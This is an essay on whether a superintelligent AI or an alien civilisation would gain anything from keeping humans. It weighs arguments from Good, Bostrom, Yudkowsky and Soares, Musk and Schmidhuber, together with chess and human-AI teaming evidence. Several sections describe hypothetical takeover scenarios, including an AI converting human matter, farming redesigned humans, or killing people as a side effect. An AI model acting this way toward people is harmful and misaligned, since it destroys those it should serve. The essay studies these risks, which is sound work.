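# Would humans have anything to offer a far more intelligent civilisation?

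## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The question is what a mind far more intelligent than ours would gain from the existence of human beings, and whether that would give it a reason to keep them. The mind might be an artificial one that people built, or a civilisation that developed around another star. Some writers hold that we would have nothing to offer, because such a mind could predict what we do and would already know, or could quickly find out, whatever we discover. Others expect it to keep us out of curiosity, for amusement, for trade, or because our history is separate from its own.

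Suppose an artificial mind can out-think all of humanity put together. It has read everything people have published, designs and repairs its own hardware, and runs its own power stations. It asks what, if anything, it would lose if every human were gone tomorrow, and how that compares with the land and energy we take up. Whether it has a motive to attack us or a duty to spare us is a separate question.

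Such a mind is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from dealing with other people and judging wisely to doing creative work in science. Large companies and the scientific community don't qualify. They can do things that no single person can, but they are worse than a person at many others. The scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example. The philosopher David Chalmers requires a wider gap in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

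The answer depends on how large a gap in intelligence we assume. A brilliant scientist still reads other people's papers. Biologists don't consult mice, but they learn a great deal by studying them, which suggests that a creature with no ideas worth hearing may have something else to offer.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at every kind of thinking. "Greater mind" is a looser term that also covers an advanced alien civilisation. Neither philosopher's definition requires consciousness. Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and Chalmers, for his argument, measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A mind could therefore meet either definition without getting bored or lonely, or having any taste in music.

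### What humans might offer

Labour is the oldest candidate for what humans could offer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Machines would need people to feed and mend them, build their successors and reuse the remains of dead ones. If mankind vanished, he thought, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every animal in Great Britain died and no ship could land. He thought this arrangement would last until machines could reproduce without us. The mind in the simple case can already do so, because it has its own factories and power stations.

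Human labour might still have some value through comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other goods to make it than a partner would, even when the partner is better at making everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because she can't spend the hours she types on surgery.

Humans could also offer discoveries (such as proofs, theories and inventions), advice in the form of a second opinion from a differently built mind, and art. Discoveries and works of art outlast the act of making them. Once someone has written down a proof or recorded a song, anyone with a copy has it.

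Humans could also be worth studying as a source of data on how brains like ours work, how languages drift and how crowds panic. How much new data we supply depends partly on our predictability, meaning how much of a person's or a society's behaviour a given predictor can correctly forecast from given data. A predictor that never errs about us learns nothing new by watching us. We are also evidence about how civilisations arise. A greater mind that knows only its own past has one example, and ours would be a second. Finally, we could offer company or amusement to a mind that wanted either.

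A far more intelligent civilisation could have a terminal or an instrumental interest in knowledge about humans. A terminal interest is wanting to know something for its own sake, as some people want to know about Etruscan pottery. An instrumental interest is wanting to know it because it helps with another goal. Decision theory measures instrumental interest by the value of information, which is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision.

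Suppose, for example, that a greater mind has detected a third civilisation and must choose whether to approach it. Approaching a peaceful civilisation gains 10 units of whatever the mind values, approaching a hostile one loses 30, and staying away changes nothing. The mind puts the chance of peace at 70 per cent, so the expected worth of approaching is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and it stays away. Now suppose that studying humans would tell it for certain which kind of civilisation it faced. It would approach only in the peaceful case, for an expected worth of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Without the study it would get 0, so the study is worth 7 units. But approaching is worthwhile only when the chance of peace is above 75 per cent. If human history could raise the estimate to 74 per cent at most, the mind would still stay away, and our history would be worth nothing to that decision.

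### Having something to offer and being cared about

Having something to offer is different from being cared about. A mind that cared about us for our own sake would need nothing in return, so arguments from our value are meant for a mind that doesn't care about us. Alexey Turchin relies on this difference in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), an open letter to machines that do not yet exist. Turchin mainly addresses an AI that is not friendly to people, and notes that a benevolent one "may not need to read it". The abstract names the intended reader as a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a machine whose goal has nothing to do with people. The letter is meant to persuade such a machine that preserving human lives serves its own interest.

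The statistician I. J. Good was one of the first people to work out the consequences of very intelligent machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and he did not suggest that people might protect themselves by staying useful.

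*Its Favorite Things*, in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues as two separate points that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

A terminal interest is different from care, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve valuing something for its own sake. An entomologist may love beetles with no further purpose and still pin them to a board, because she values knowledge of them for its own sake without valuing their welfare.

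### Three conditions, and the case of the hens

An argument that a greater mind would keep us for our value has to establish three things:

1. The greater mind wants the thing we supply.
2. Humans are worth their cost as a source of it, given the alternatives.
3. Getting it requires living people in good condition.

The second condition needs two more terms. A substitute is anything that supplies what humans supply, such as a record, a simulation or a purpose-built mind. Opportunity cost is what resources would yield in their best other use. Besides providing our food and heating, a greater mind that keeps humans gives up whatever it could have made from the land, sunlight and matter we use. We can be useful and still fail this condition if a substitute does the same job with fewer resources, or if the resources we use would be worth more in another use.

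Hens are a good test because people keep enormous numbers of them for one product. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. Hens meet the first condition because people want eggs, and the second because nobody currently has a more efficient way to make them. They only partly meet the third, good condition, because a hen must be alive and well enough to lay but need not be contented. Farms that cared mainly about egg count found that the cheapest way to get the most eggs was to keep the birds in very unpleasant conditions.

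Over the centuries, farmers replaced the hens they started with by breeding faster layers and, for meat, birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Demand for eggs gave farmers a reason to maintain the supply of eggs, but no reason to keep the original hens. The second condition can also lapse. Several companies are now trying to make beef without cattle, and if they succeed at a low enough price, there will be far fewer cows. The pressure to treat hens better has come from people who care what happens to hens, and more demand for eggs would not have produced it.

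Butler looked at the same relation and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that we treat our horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness", so the machines would be kind to us, and man would probably be better off tame than wild. He has a point about working animals, since an owner who neglects a horse until it goes lame loses its labour. Self-interest gives an owner some reason to treat an animal well when its product depends on its health, but much less when the product comes anyway, as eggs do. If a greater mind valued us for what we produce, its treatment of us would therefore depend on which product it wanted and how badly we could live before that product suffered.

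A single offer has to meet all three conditions. Our mathematics would not qualify if a greater mind wanted the theorems but could find them more easily by itself, and human company, which only living people can supply, would not qualify if that mind did not want company. If no offer met all three conditions, our usefulness would not protect us, but a greater mind might still leave us alone because it cared about us, because we were far away, or because removing us was not worth the trouble.

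### Where the question comes from

The question comes partly from the debate about why advanced aliens, if there are any, have not contacted us. Any answer that assumes they could reach us has to account for their motives. They might gain nothing from talking to us, or they might gain something that talking would spoil. The second possibility is one way to make sense of the zoo hypothesis, the proposal that advanced aliens know of us and deliberately leave us alone.

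The other source is writing on machine intelligence. The timeline of early statements in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip our feeble powers and that we should expect them at some stage to take control.

The two cases differ in ways that affect what we could offer. Aliens would have their own history to compare with ours, and would know little about us until they looked. A machine built on Earth might start with most of what humans have ever written down, so it would already have the data that is easiest to get from us. It would also share our planet, so our farms and cities would occupy land it could use for something else, which would not be a concern for a civilisation forty light years away.

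### The last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good therefore concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This sentence, the most quoted in the literature on machine intelligence, bears directly on what our discoveries would be worth. Writers who quote it often leave out the condition, and Chalmers and Gizmodo both end the quotation just before it.

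With the proviso in place, Good is talking about *our* needs. People who have an obedient inventor better than themselves can stop inventing. Whether the inventor needs anything from us depends on a further point, which Bostrom makes in a short essay for Edge. He says that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than we are. If so, it could make any discovery that we could, and a human discovery would be worth at most the effort it saved the superintelligence. Suppose a discovery is worth *v* to the superintelligence, and finding it unaided would take resources worth *c*. Then our having found it first is worth the smaller of *v* and *c*, and keeping the discoverers is worthwhile only if that amount exceeds the value of the resources needed to keep them.

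The ceiling could be very low. In the same essay, Bostrom says that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. If that ratio applied to thought as a whole, ten years of a mathematician's work would save the machine about five minutes. But some discoveries depend on waiting for something to happen, such as an embryo growing or a distant star brightening, and these would take a fast thinker nearly as long as a slow one. The history of science is also relevant to *c*, since it contains many cases of multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery.

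Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) saw a possible exception himself. He expected that human scientists "might have to take a back seat", but he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, machines would write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which is a reason for some caution about his odds. An associate editor of the volume added a note suggesting a different exception, that human scientists in some very hard fields might get the right clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The note's example, psychical research, now looks weak, but the idea does not depend on it. If living a human life gives hints that a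 machine cannot get any other way, *c* could be large.

Calling the machine a superintelligence already rules most of this out. Chalmers openly states the underlying assumption that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. If there were many separate abilities instead, a machine might be better than us at engineering but worse at something else, which we could continue to sell to it. It would then not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The argument from Good's remark holds for minds that meet the definition, but whether anyone will build one that meets it in every field is a separate question.

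Even for such a mind, the remark applies only to what thinking can produce. A clever enough mind can find a proof by reasoning, but it can't recover the text of a lost play by Sophocles that way, or learn what a particular village believed about the moon in 1340. It would have to get such facts from surviving records or from people who still know them.

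## The case that humans would have nothing to offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case that a superintelligence would have no use for us. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and they make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. With an added premise about prediction, on which they hardly rely themselves, the argument runs as follows:

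1. A mind with a good enough model of us has nothing left to learn from watching us.
2. Whatever we could discover, it already knows or can find faster.
3. For almost any goal it might have, some other use of the same matter and energy does better than living people do.
4. So it would preserve us only if it cared about us.

The case depends mostly on the claim about matter and energy. If that claim held for every goal, the claims about watching and discovery would be unnecessary, because studying people and consulting them are just two of the things a mind could do with the resources we use. Those two claims matter because we look hardest to replace as a source of information, and people seem the obvious source of facts about people.

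### Nothing left to learn from watching

The better an observer can predict us, the less it learns by watching. Suppose a person is about to choose between two doors. An observer that gives each door a 50 per cent chance gains one bit of information from seeing the choice. An observer that is already 99 per cent sure gains about 0.08 bits on average, and one that is certain and right gains nothing. So if a mind could predict people perfectly, it would have nothing left to learn from watching them. Whether any mind could predict people that well is an empirical question, and tests of prediction provide some evidence on it.

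In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mind that wanted something to study could build other minds, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating ones would not be human. They add that if it cared about its own history, it could keep a digital record of how our atoms used to be arranged. Because these replies are about substitutes for people, they would work equally well if people remained hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore do not need the premise that a far more intelligent mind could predict people, and they do not defend it.

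The argument also does not cover the period when such a mind is still learning to model us. It would need data then, and living people are a large source of that data. That would give it a reason to keep us, but only until its model was good enough.

### From symmetry to farms

Yudkowsky and Soares work out the argument about better uses of matter in detail, in response to two opposing views. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because we are such good simplifiers. The AI company xAI plans to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, hoping it will value us for generating truths and inspiring curiosity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an example about symmetry, because they think "truth" and "beauty" sound so pleasant that readers stop checking the reasoning.

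Suppose a laboratory produces a smarter-than-human AI that cares about symmetry. The atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and the atoms in our cities could form factories that make symmetrical objects faster than we do. So it would be a mistake to argue that the AI would spare us because our left and right halves match, or value our industry because we make millions of car wheels. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this mistake to the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity although better generators exist.

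They then grant, for the sake of argument, that the AI has a very odd notion of symmetry that only human beings satisfy. The people alive today are still not the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would get more of what it wanted by repeatedly cloning the most symmetrical person, or by engineering new people to be more symmetrical still. It could also support more of them with the same resources if it stored them close together instead of letting them walk around, and the likely result is a farm. The AI would control reproduction too, since even farmers who are fond of their cattle decide which animals mate.

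An AI could want humans and have no substitute for them without anyone now living gaining anything, because the third condition, that getting what it wants requires living people in good condition, is still unmet. Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI that wants truths would treat us no better, because some possible truth-producers would take fewer resources to feed than the present population, and some would be more productive.

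The example convincingly shows that liking some quality people have is not enough to protect them. The claim about almost any goal depends on two further assumptions.

One assumption is that the mind pushes its preference to the limit, whereas most people who admire symmetrical buildings don't want to demolish the others. Suppose a unit of resources yields 1 unit of symmetry if spent on people and 1.01 if spent on wheels. A mind that only wants to maximise symmetry will spend everything on wheels, even though the difference is small. But if each extra wheel is worth a little less to it than the last, and people supply a slightly different kind of symmetry, the best plan may include some of both.

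Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI would bother to keep us only if we were the best way to achieve some preference it has, and that for almost any preference we are not. The other assumption is that none of the AI's preferences is an exception. One exception would be enough, and a complicated mind may have many preferences. If the chance that humans are the best means were one in a thousand for each preference, independently of the rest, a mind with a hundred preferences would have a chance of 1 − 0.999^100, or just under 10 per cent, of having at least one exception. With ten thousand preferences it would almost certainly have one. The claim therefore needs the chance for each preference to be so small that an exception is unlikely even across all the AI's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate neither that chance nor the number of preferences.

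They argue that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. That is true, but the scenarios need not be equally likely, and an AI that learned from human writing might be more drawn to human things than one picked at random from all possible AIs. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Clara Collier complains that it contains "premises that aren't fully explained", and her complaint applies to this one. Even so, the farm is a good reason not to take much comfort from this weakness in the argument. Even if an AI had a preference that humans served best, that would protect us only if the AI could not satisfy it with penned and redesigned people.

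### Teams of people and chess engines

The claim that we would have nothing useful to tell a greater mind is easier to test, because people already work with programs that outperform them at particular tasks. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a human who helped a superintelligence build a power plant or design an experiment would only slow it down. Their evidence is that a human and an AI playing chess together beat a lone human but lose to a lone AI, and that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose worse than the AI alone.

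Humans once had something to offer chess programs. Eight "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 were open to humans, programs, and "centaurs", teams in which a human consulted a program and made the final choice. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human.

The lead may have been narrower than the prizes suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from those tournaments with about as many by programs playing alone in the same years, using a later, stronger program to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played the move that program rated best, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors.

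In centaur chess, the human often wasn't contributing chess judgement. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) says the human's usual job was to decide which program to follow when several disagreed, until the programs became so strong that the job stopped making sense. The writer Gwern, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), puts the centaur era in chess at "barely a decade" and thinks it would have been shorter if more people had worked seriously on chess programs. One commenter objected that chess is a poor guide to human work in general because it has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players. Gwern replied that people had been happy to draw general lessons from chess while those lessons favoured humans, which is a fair criticism of those people but doesn't answer the objection.

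Shoresh and Loewenstein then studied why a weaker partner stops helping. They built simulated teams from two chess programs. Maia learned only from human games and plays like a strong amateur, while Leela learned only by playing itself. Each team played against the engine Stockfish. When Maia and Leela disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. A win counted as 1 point and a draw as ½.

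When the partners were similar in strength, the team did much better than either alone. Maia averaged 0.40 by itself and Leela 0.35. With a very strong chess engine as manager, the team averaged about 0.50. It averaged 0.54 when the manager was a network that started with no knowledge of chess and learned by trial and error which partner to trust in which position. The researchers also tried an "oracle" manager, which could simulate both partners and the opponent before choosing, and the team reached 0.80. They then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions. Under the two realistic managers, Maia still helped the team somewhat after the first increase in strength, but not after later ones. Under the oracle, the team still gained considerably even when the partners were very unequal.

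The weaker player still had a few moves that were better for the team than the stronger player's. These moves mattered a lot, but nobody without the oracle's knowledge could pick them out. The oracle succeeds because it can work out what the weaker player would do, and a mind that can do that has no need to ask. A greater mind might therefore be good at noticing the rare occasions when we were right, but it wouldn't need our advice to do so. Maia is itself a program that stands in for human players, so the experiment suggests that a human way of playing might stay useful to a far stronger partner, but that a copy of it could replace the humans.

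### Experiments with people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks than chess. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. They expressed 370 comparisons from these experiments as effect sizes, using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A positive *g* in the table means that the team did better.

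| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
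| The same, where the people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people did better with the AI's help than alone, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The last two rows matter most for a superintelligence, which by definition is always the stronger partner. One research group in the sample ran the same experiment on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

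These losses are weaker evidence against us than they look, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a human made the final decision after hearing from the AI. The experiments therefore mostly measure how well people use an AI's advice. A superintelligence would make the decision itself and could ignore any advice that didn't help, so human advisers could waste its time but not make its decisions worse.

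Whether they could raise it is a question about the value of information, and an opinion that never changes the decision has no value. Suppose that half of the hotel reviews are fake, that the AI and the person err independently, that each is equally accurate on both kinds of review, and that neither indicates how sure they are. When the AI calls a review fake and the person calls it genuine, the review is fake more than two times in three. The best policy is therefore to follow the AI every time, and the person's opinion adds nothing. It would help only if the AI could tell which reviews people judge well. The chess managers had the same difficulty with Maia.

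Creative tasks are the exception in the table. The gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could easily be zero, but the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work mixes inspiration, which people supplied, with routine filling-in, which the AI did at least as well as people. If so, humans would have nothing to add to the creative work of a mind that was also better at inspiration.

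Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern but has not settled how fixed it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss in the 2024 analysis disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, which could have meant that newer systems made better partners. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI on an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, and found that teams of people and AI showed a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two working alone. The loss falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The estimate draws on only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons, because few studies had tested the AI alone, and AI agents found the papers and extracted the data while the researchers checked small samples. Teams did better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task.

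Some of the loss may also come from inexperience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses all 74 papers behind the 2024 study. Most experimenters had overlooked features that help participants learn, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. When participants got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, the teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Teams given explanations without feedback tended to do worse than the better of the two alone.

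All of this supports the claim that human help loses its value as the gap in ability grows, and the support is fairly good for advice on well-defined tasks. But none of the experiments involved a superintelligence. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also leave out any task that people and AI can do only together.

### Advice from designed minds

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if varied advice would help a superintelligence, humans would not be the best source of it. A weaker partner that thinks differently might be worth consulting, because groups with varied members often notice mistakes that a group of similar people would miss, and a superintelligence may have blind spots of its own. But they argue that it could instead design a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from one another far more than humans do and would need much less energy.

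Chess offers some evidence that designed variety works. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) turned AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, into a team of players with different styles and favourite openings, and added a method for choosing between their ideas. The team was 50 Elo rating points stronger than AlphaZero, which corresponds to scoring about 57 per cent against it. Programs gave the advice, and a program also did the choosing, which was once the centaur's special skill.

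However, all the players on that team were variants of one program, so the result does not show that designed minds can be more varied than people. Yudkowsky and Soares assert this without arguing for it, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Humans share one kind of brain and one evolutionary past, and their minds make up a small part of the range of possible minds. A designer who could choose freely from the whole range could copy any human style of thought and add others.

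A superintelligence that builds its own critics may pass its blind spots on to them, because it cannot deliberately correct for a gap it doesn't know about. It can also edit or delete a critic whose objections it dislikes. People value outside reviewers partly because they don't have that kind of control over them. A superintelligence could reduce some of these problems by varying its critics' designs at random and then leaving them alone, and humans who lived at its mercy would not be very independent critics either. The advantage of humans would be that they came about without it. This is a narrower claim than that diverse viewpoints help, and it is weaker still for an AI that learned to think from human writing.

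### What the bees supply

Species of very unequal intelligence can still benefit each other, as humans and honeybees do. People could exterminate bees, which sting and are sometimes a nuisance, but since we learned what pollination does, we have had good reason to help them flourish, whether or not we are fond of them. If bees could have worried about the rise of humans ten thousand years ago, they would probably not have thought of visiting flowers as a service to anybody. Similarly, our failure to name something a greater mind would want from us is only weak evidence that no such thing exists.

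Intelligence may also make cooperation easier. People can't explain to ants what they want done, but a superintelligence could explain its wishes to us. If it wanted rare orchids, it could build robots to search the forests or ask people, who already have legs, eyes and some local knowledge.

The reply is that bees are safe only until something pollinates better. Dineen, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a student's summary of the printed book, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with horses, which people fed and looked after while they needed them for transport, and stopped needing when something more efficient came along. Greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with a weaker species, but also easier to replace one. We still depend on bees because we cannot yet build, for the price of a beehive, a small flying machine that feeds, repairs and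 copies itself.

The strength of the reply depends on how soon a greater mind could build such things. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any intelligence with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could make its own self-replicating factories. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* answers that it is probably not that simple, and that the first four chapters of their own book help show why. There they argue that AI models are too complex for their makers to design them to follow instructions predictably. If complexity can defeat the people designing an AI, it might also delay an AI trying to design something as intricate as a living cell. That would lengthen the period in which we were useful, perhaps by a lot, but would not make it permanent, because a mind whose supplier is unreliable and uses many resources would still have reason to look for a better one.

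The bees are therefore evidence against any claim that a large gap in intelligence makes the weaker side useless, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its usefulness would last. The final step of the argument, that only care would preserve us, concerns what happens once we are no longer useful. A mind with no use for us and no feelings about us might ignore us, as we ignore most plankton. Soares does not expect this to save us. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

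A little care might not be enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would have to care about us at least a little to keep us alive and well, but that doesn't settle how much care would be enough. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example of orangutans. Most people bear them no ill will and would prefer, other things being equal, that they thrived in the wild, but people keep clearing their forests for the land.

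## The case that a curious mind would find humans interesting

A mind that doesn't care about people might still be curious about them. If curiosity were enough to keep us alive, nobody would need to solve the harder problem of making a machine care. Elon Musk based the safety plan of his AI company, xAI, on the hope that it would be enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber's older theory of curiosity offers a way to test that hope, because it includes a formula for when a learner finds something interesting and when it loses interest.

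### Musk's argument

In July 2023, when xAI was new, Musk argued that a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would favour humanity because humanity makes the universe much more interesting, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critical essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes his argument. Musk preferred this approach to programming morality into a machine, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a machine taught to be good might flip and become the opposite. Alexander replied that there was little evidence of such flips, and that a curious machine could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

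Musk gave a fuller version in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 5 February 2026. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026) covered the interview for its forecasts about the national debt. Musk reasoned that a mind must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so a mind with that aim would want more intelligence, of more kinds, lasting longer. It would also want to know where humanity is going. He argued that by eliminating us, it would gain very few extra robots or solar cells and lose both the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how we develop. Musk called these "only probabilities" and allowed that an AI might not keep to its mission.

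The argument is stronger than the comparison with Mars suggests, because humans only have to teach the mind more than a few extra robots would, even if we aren't the most interesting thing in the universe. Suppose that what it learns from identical robots grows with the logarithm of their number, so every doubling teaches it the same amount. If it already has a trillion robots and replaces 8 billion people with 8 billion more, it learns only about 1 per cent of what it would from a doubling. A mind that wants to learn therefore has a reason to spread its resources over many subjects, unlike an AI that only wants to maximise symmetry.

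### Patel's objection and the answer about variety

Patel objected that being more interesting than rocks isn't enough. The AI could turn our atoms into something else, and humans are probably not the most interesting thing that could be made from them. Musk answered that understanding the universe requires different kinds of intelligence as well as more of it, so a tiny increase in the number of identical robots would not make up for the loss of humanity.

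That answer deals with identical robots, but Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties. He was willing to suppose that humans would then survive as one more variety, staying on Earth while the robots took other star systems. But he doubted that humans would still be in control, and Musk agreed that they would not.

Patel could have strengthened the objection by adding, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that an AI looking for something to study could build minds more fascinating than ours. Musk's best reply is that the AI could put its new minds on another planet, or build them later, but could not get our particular future back once it had removed us. This reply is reasonable if planets are plentiful and the AI would give up little by sparing ours, but weaker if the AI can work out our future without us.

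Patel also doubted that a truth-seeking mind would be curious about everything. He said that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics, so a mind can be rigorous in one field without having good values. Musk replied that making truth-seeking part of the mission was at least better than not trying. He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness. That is a direct instruction to value humans, and if Grok followed it, we would not be relying on its curiosity.

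Musk similarly speculates that anyone running our universe as a simulation would switch it off if it were boring, so our survival may depend on staying interesting. But nobody knows what such beings would find boring.

### Schmidhuber's measure of interest

The whole comparison depends on the word "interesting", which Musk never defines. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a definition based on the idea that understanding data means finding a shorter description of it. Newton's law of gravity is short, and knowing it lets you describe the fall of thousands of apples in far fewer bits.

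Schmidhuber's learner stores everything it has ever observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward:

reward = description length before learning − description length after learning

It measures both lengths on the same data. It chooses actions to maximise this reward, so it looks for things it can't yet compress but expects to learn to compress.

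Suppose the learner has 1,000 bits of records about market days in a village and at first sees no pattern in them. Then it notices that the market follows the phases of the moon, which shortens the description to 600 bits, for a reward of 400. Allowing for feast days shortens it to 450, for a reward of 150, and a minor rule about bad weather shortens it to 440, for a reward of 10. On the next pass it finds nothing new, so the reward is 0. The learner would also get no reward from a recording of pure noise of the same size, because no amount of study would shorten it. It would get none from total darkness either, because that is already almost completely compressed.

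The rewards add up to 560, the original length minus the final one. A fixed record can therefore supply only a fixed total of interest, however the learner studies it. A greater mind might get more from the same record than we could, say by compressing it to 300 bits, but it would also get there sooner. No general method finds the shortest description of a set of data, so it could never be sure that it had finished and would have to judge when further searching was no longer worth the effort.

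Living people keep adding to the record, but new data doesn't guarantee new reward. Suppose the village produces another 100 bits of market-day data next year and the learner's existing rules encode it in 44 bits. If study doesn't reduce that number, the reward for the year is 0, even though the learner could not have predicted every market day. To stay interesting, the villagers would have to keep doing things that followed patterns the learner had not seen but could discover. Schmidhuber adds that a learner also gets bored with a subject when progress is easier on something else, so humans would have to compete with everything else it could study.

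### Interest that runs out

Schmidhuber told The Hindu, in *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they would be much more interested in others of their own kind. He made the same prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, comparing the AIs to anybody who loses interest in things he understands. His prediction is more modest than the position Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to him, that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans.

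He is still optimistic, but for a different reason. He told The Hindu that space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth, so AIs will emigrate and have very little to do with us. He added that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, and there are still lots of frogs, though he admitted that humans have accidentally wiped out many species. If he is right about emigration, we would survive because the AIs had gone elsewhere, whatever they thought of us.

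A curious machine wouldn't need us to give it puzzles either. In *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2010) describes an agent motivated to invent things that its predictor hasn't yet learned but easily could. On the podcast he described PowerPlay, a system that makes up its own problems, always looking for the easiest one it can't yet solve. Such a machine might still study humans alongside its own inventions, especially early on, but it wouldn't run out of things to do without us.

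### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, earned a reward whenever they predicted wrongly, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever it makes errors. In 1991 he pointed out that such a program would concentrate on whatever was random, because its errors there would never go away, and he began rewarding improvement in prediction instead. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

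Researchers call this failure the noisy-television problem. Imagine a program exploring a maze that contains a television, where every press of the remote brings up a random channel. A program that seeks surprise has no reason to leave. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that such a program confuses ignorance, which more data would reduce, with randomness, which it would not.

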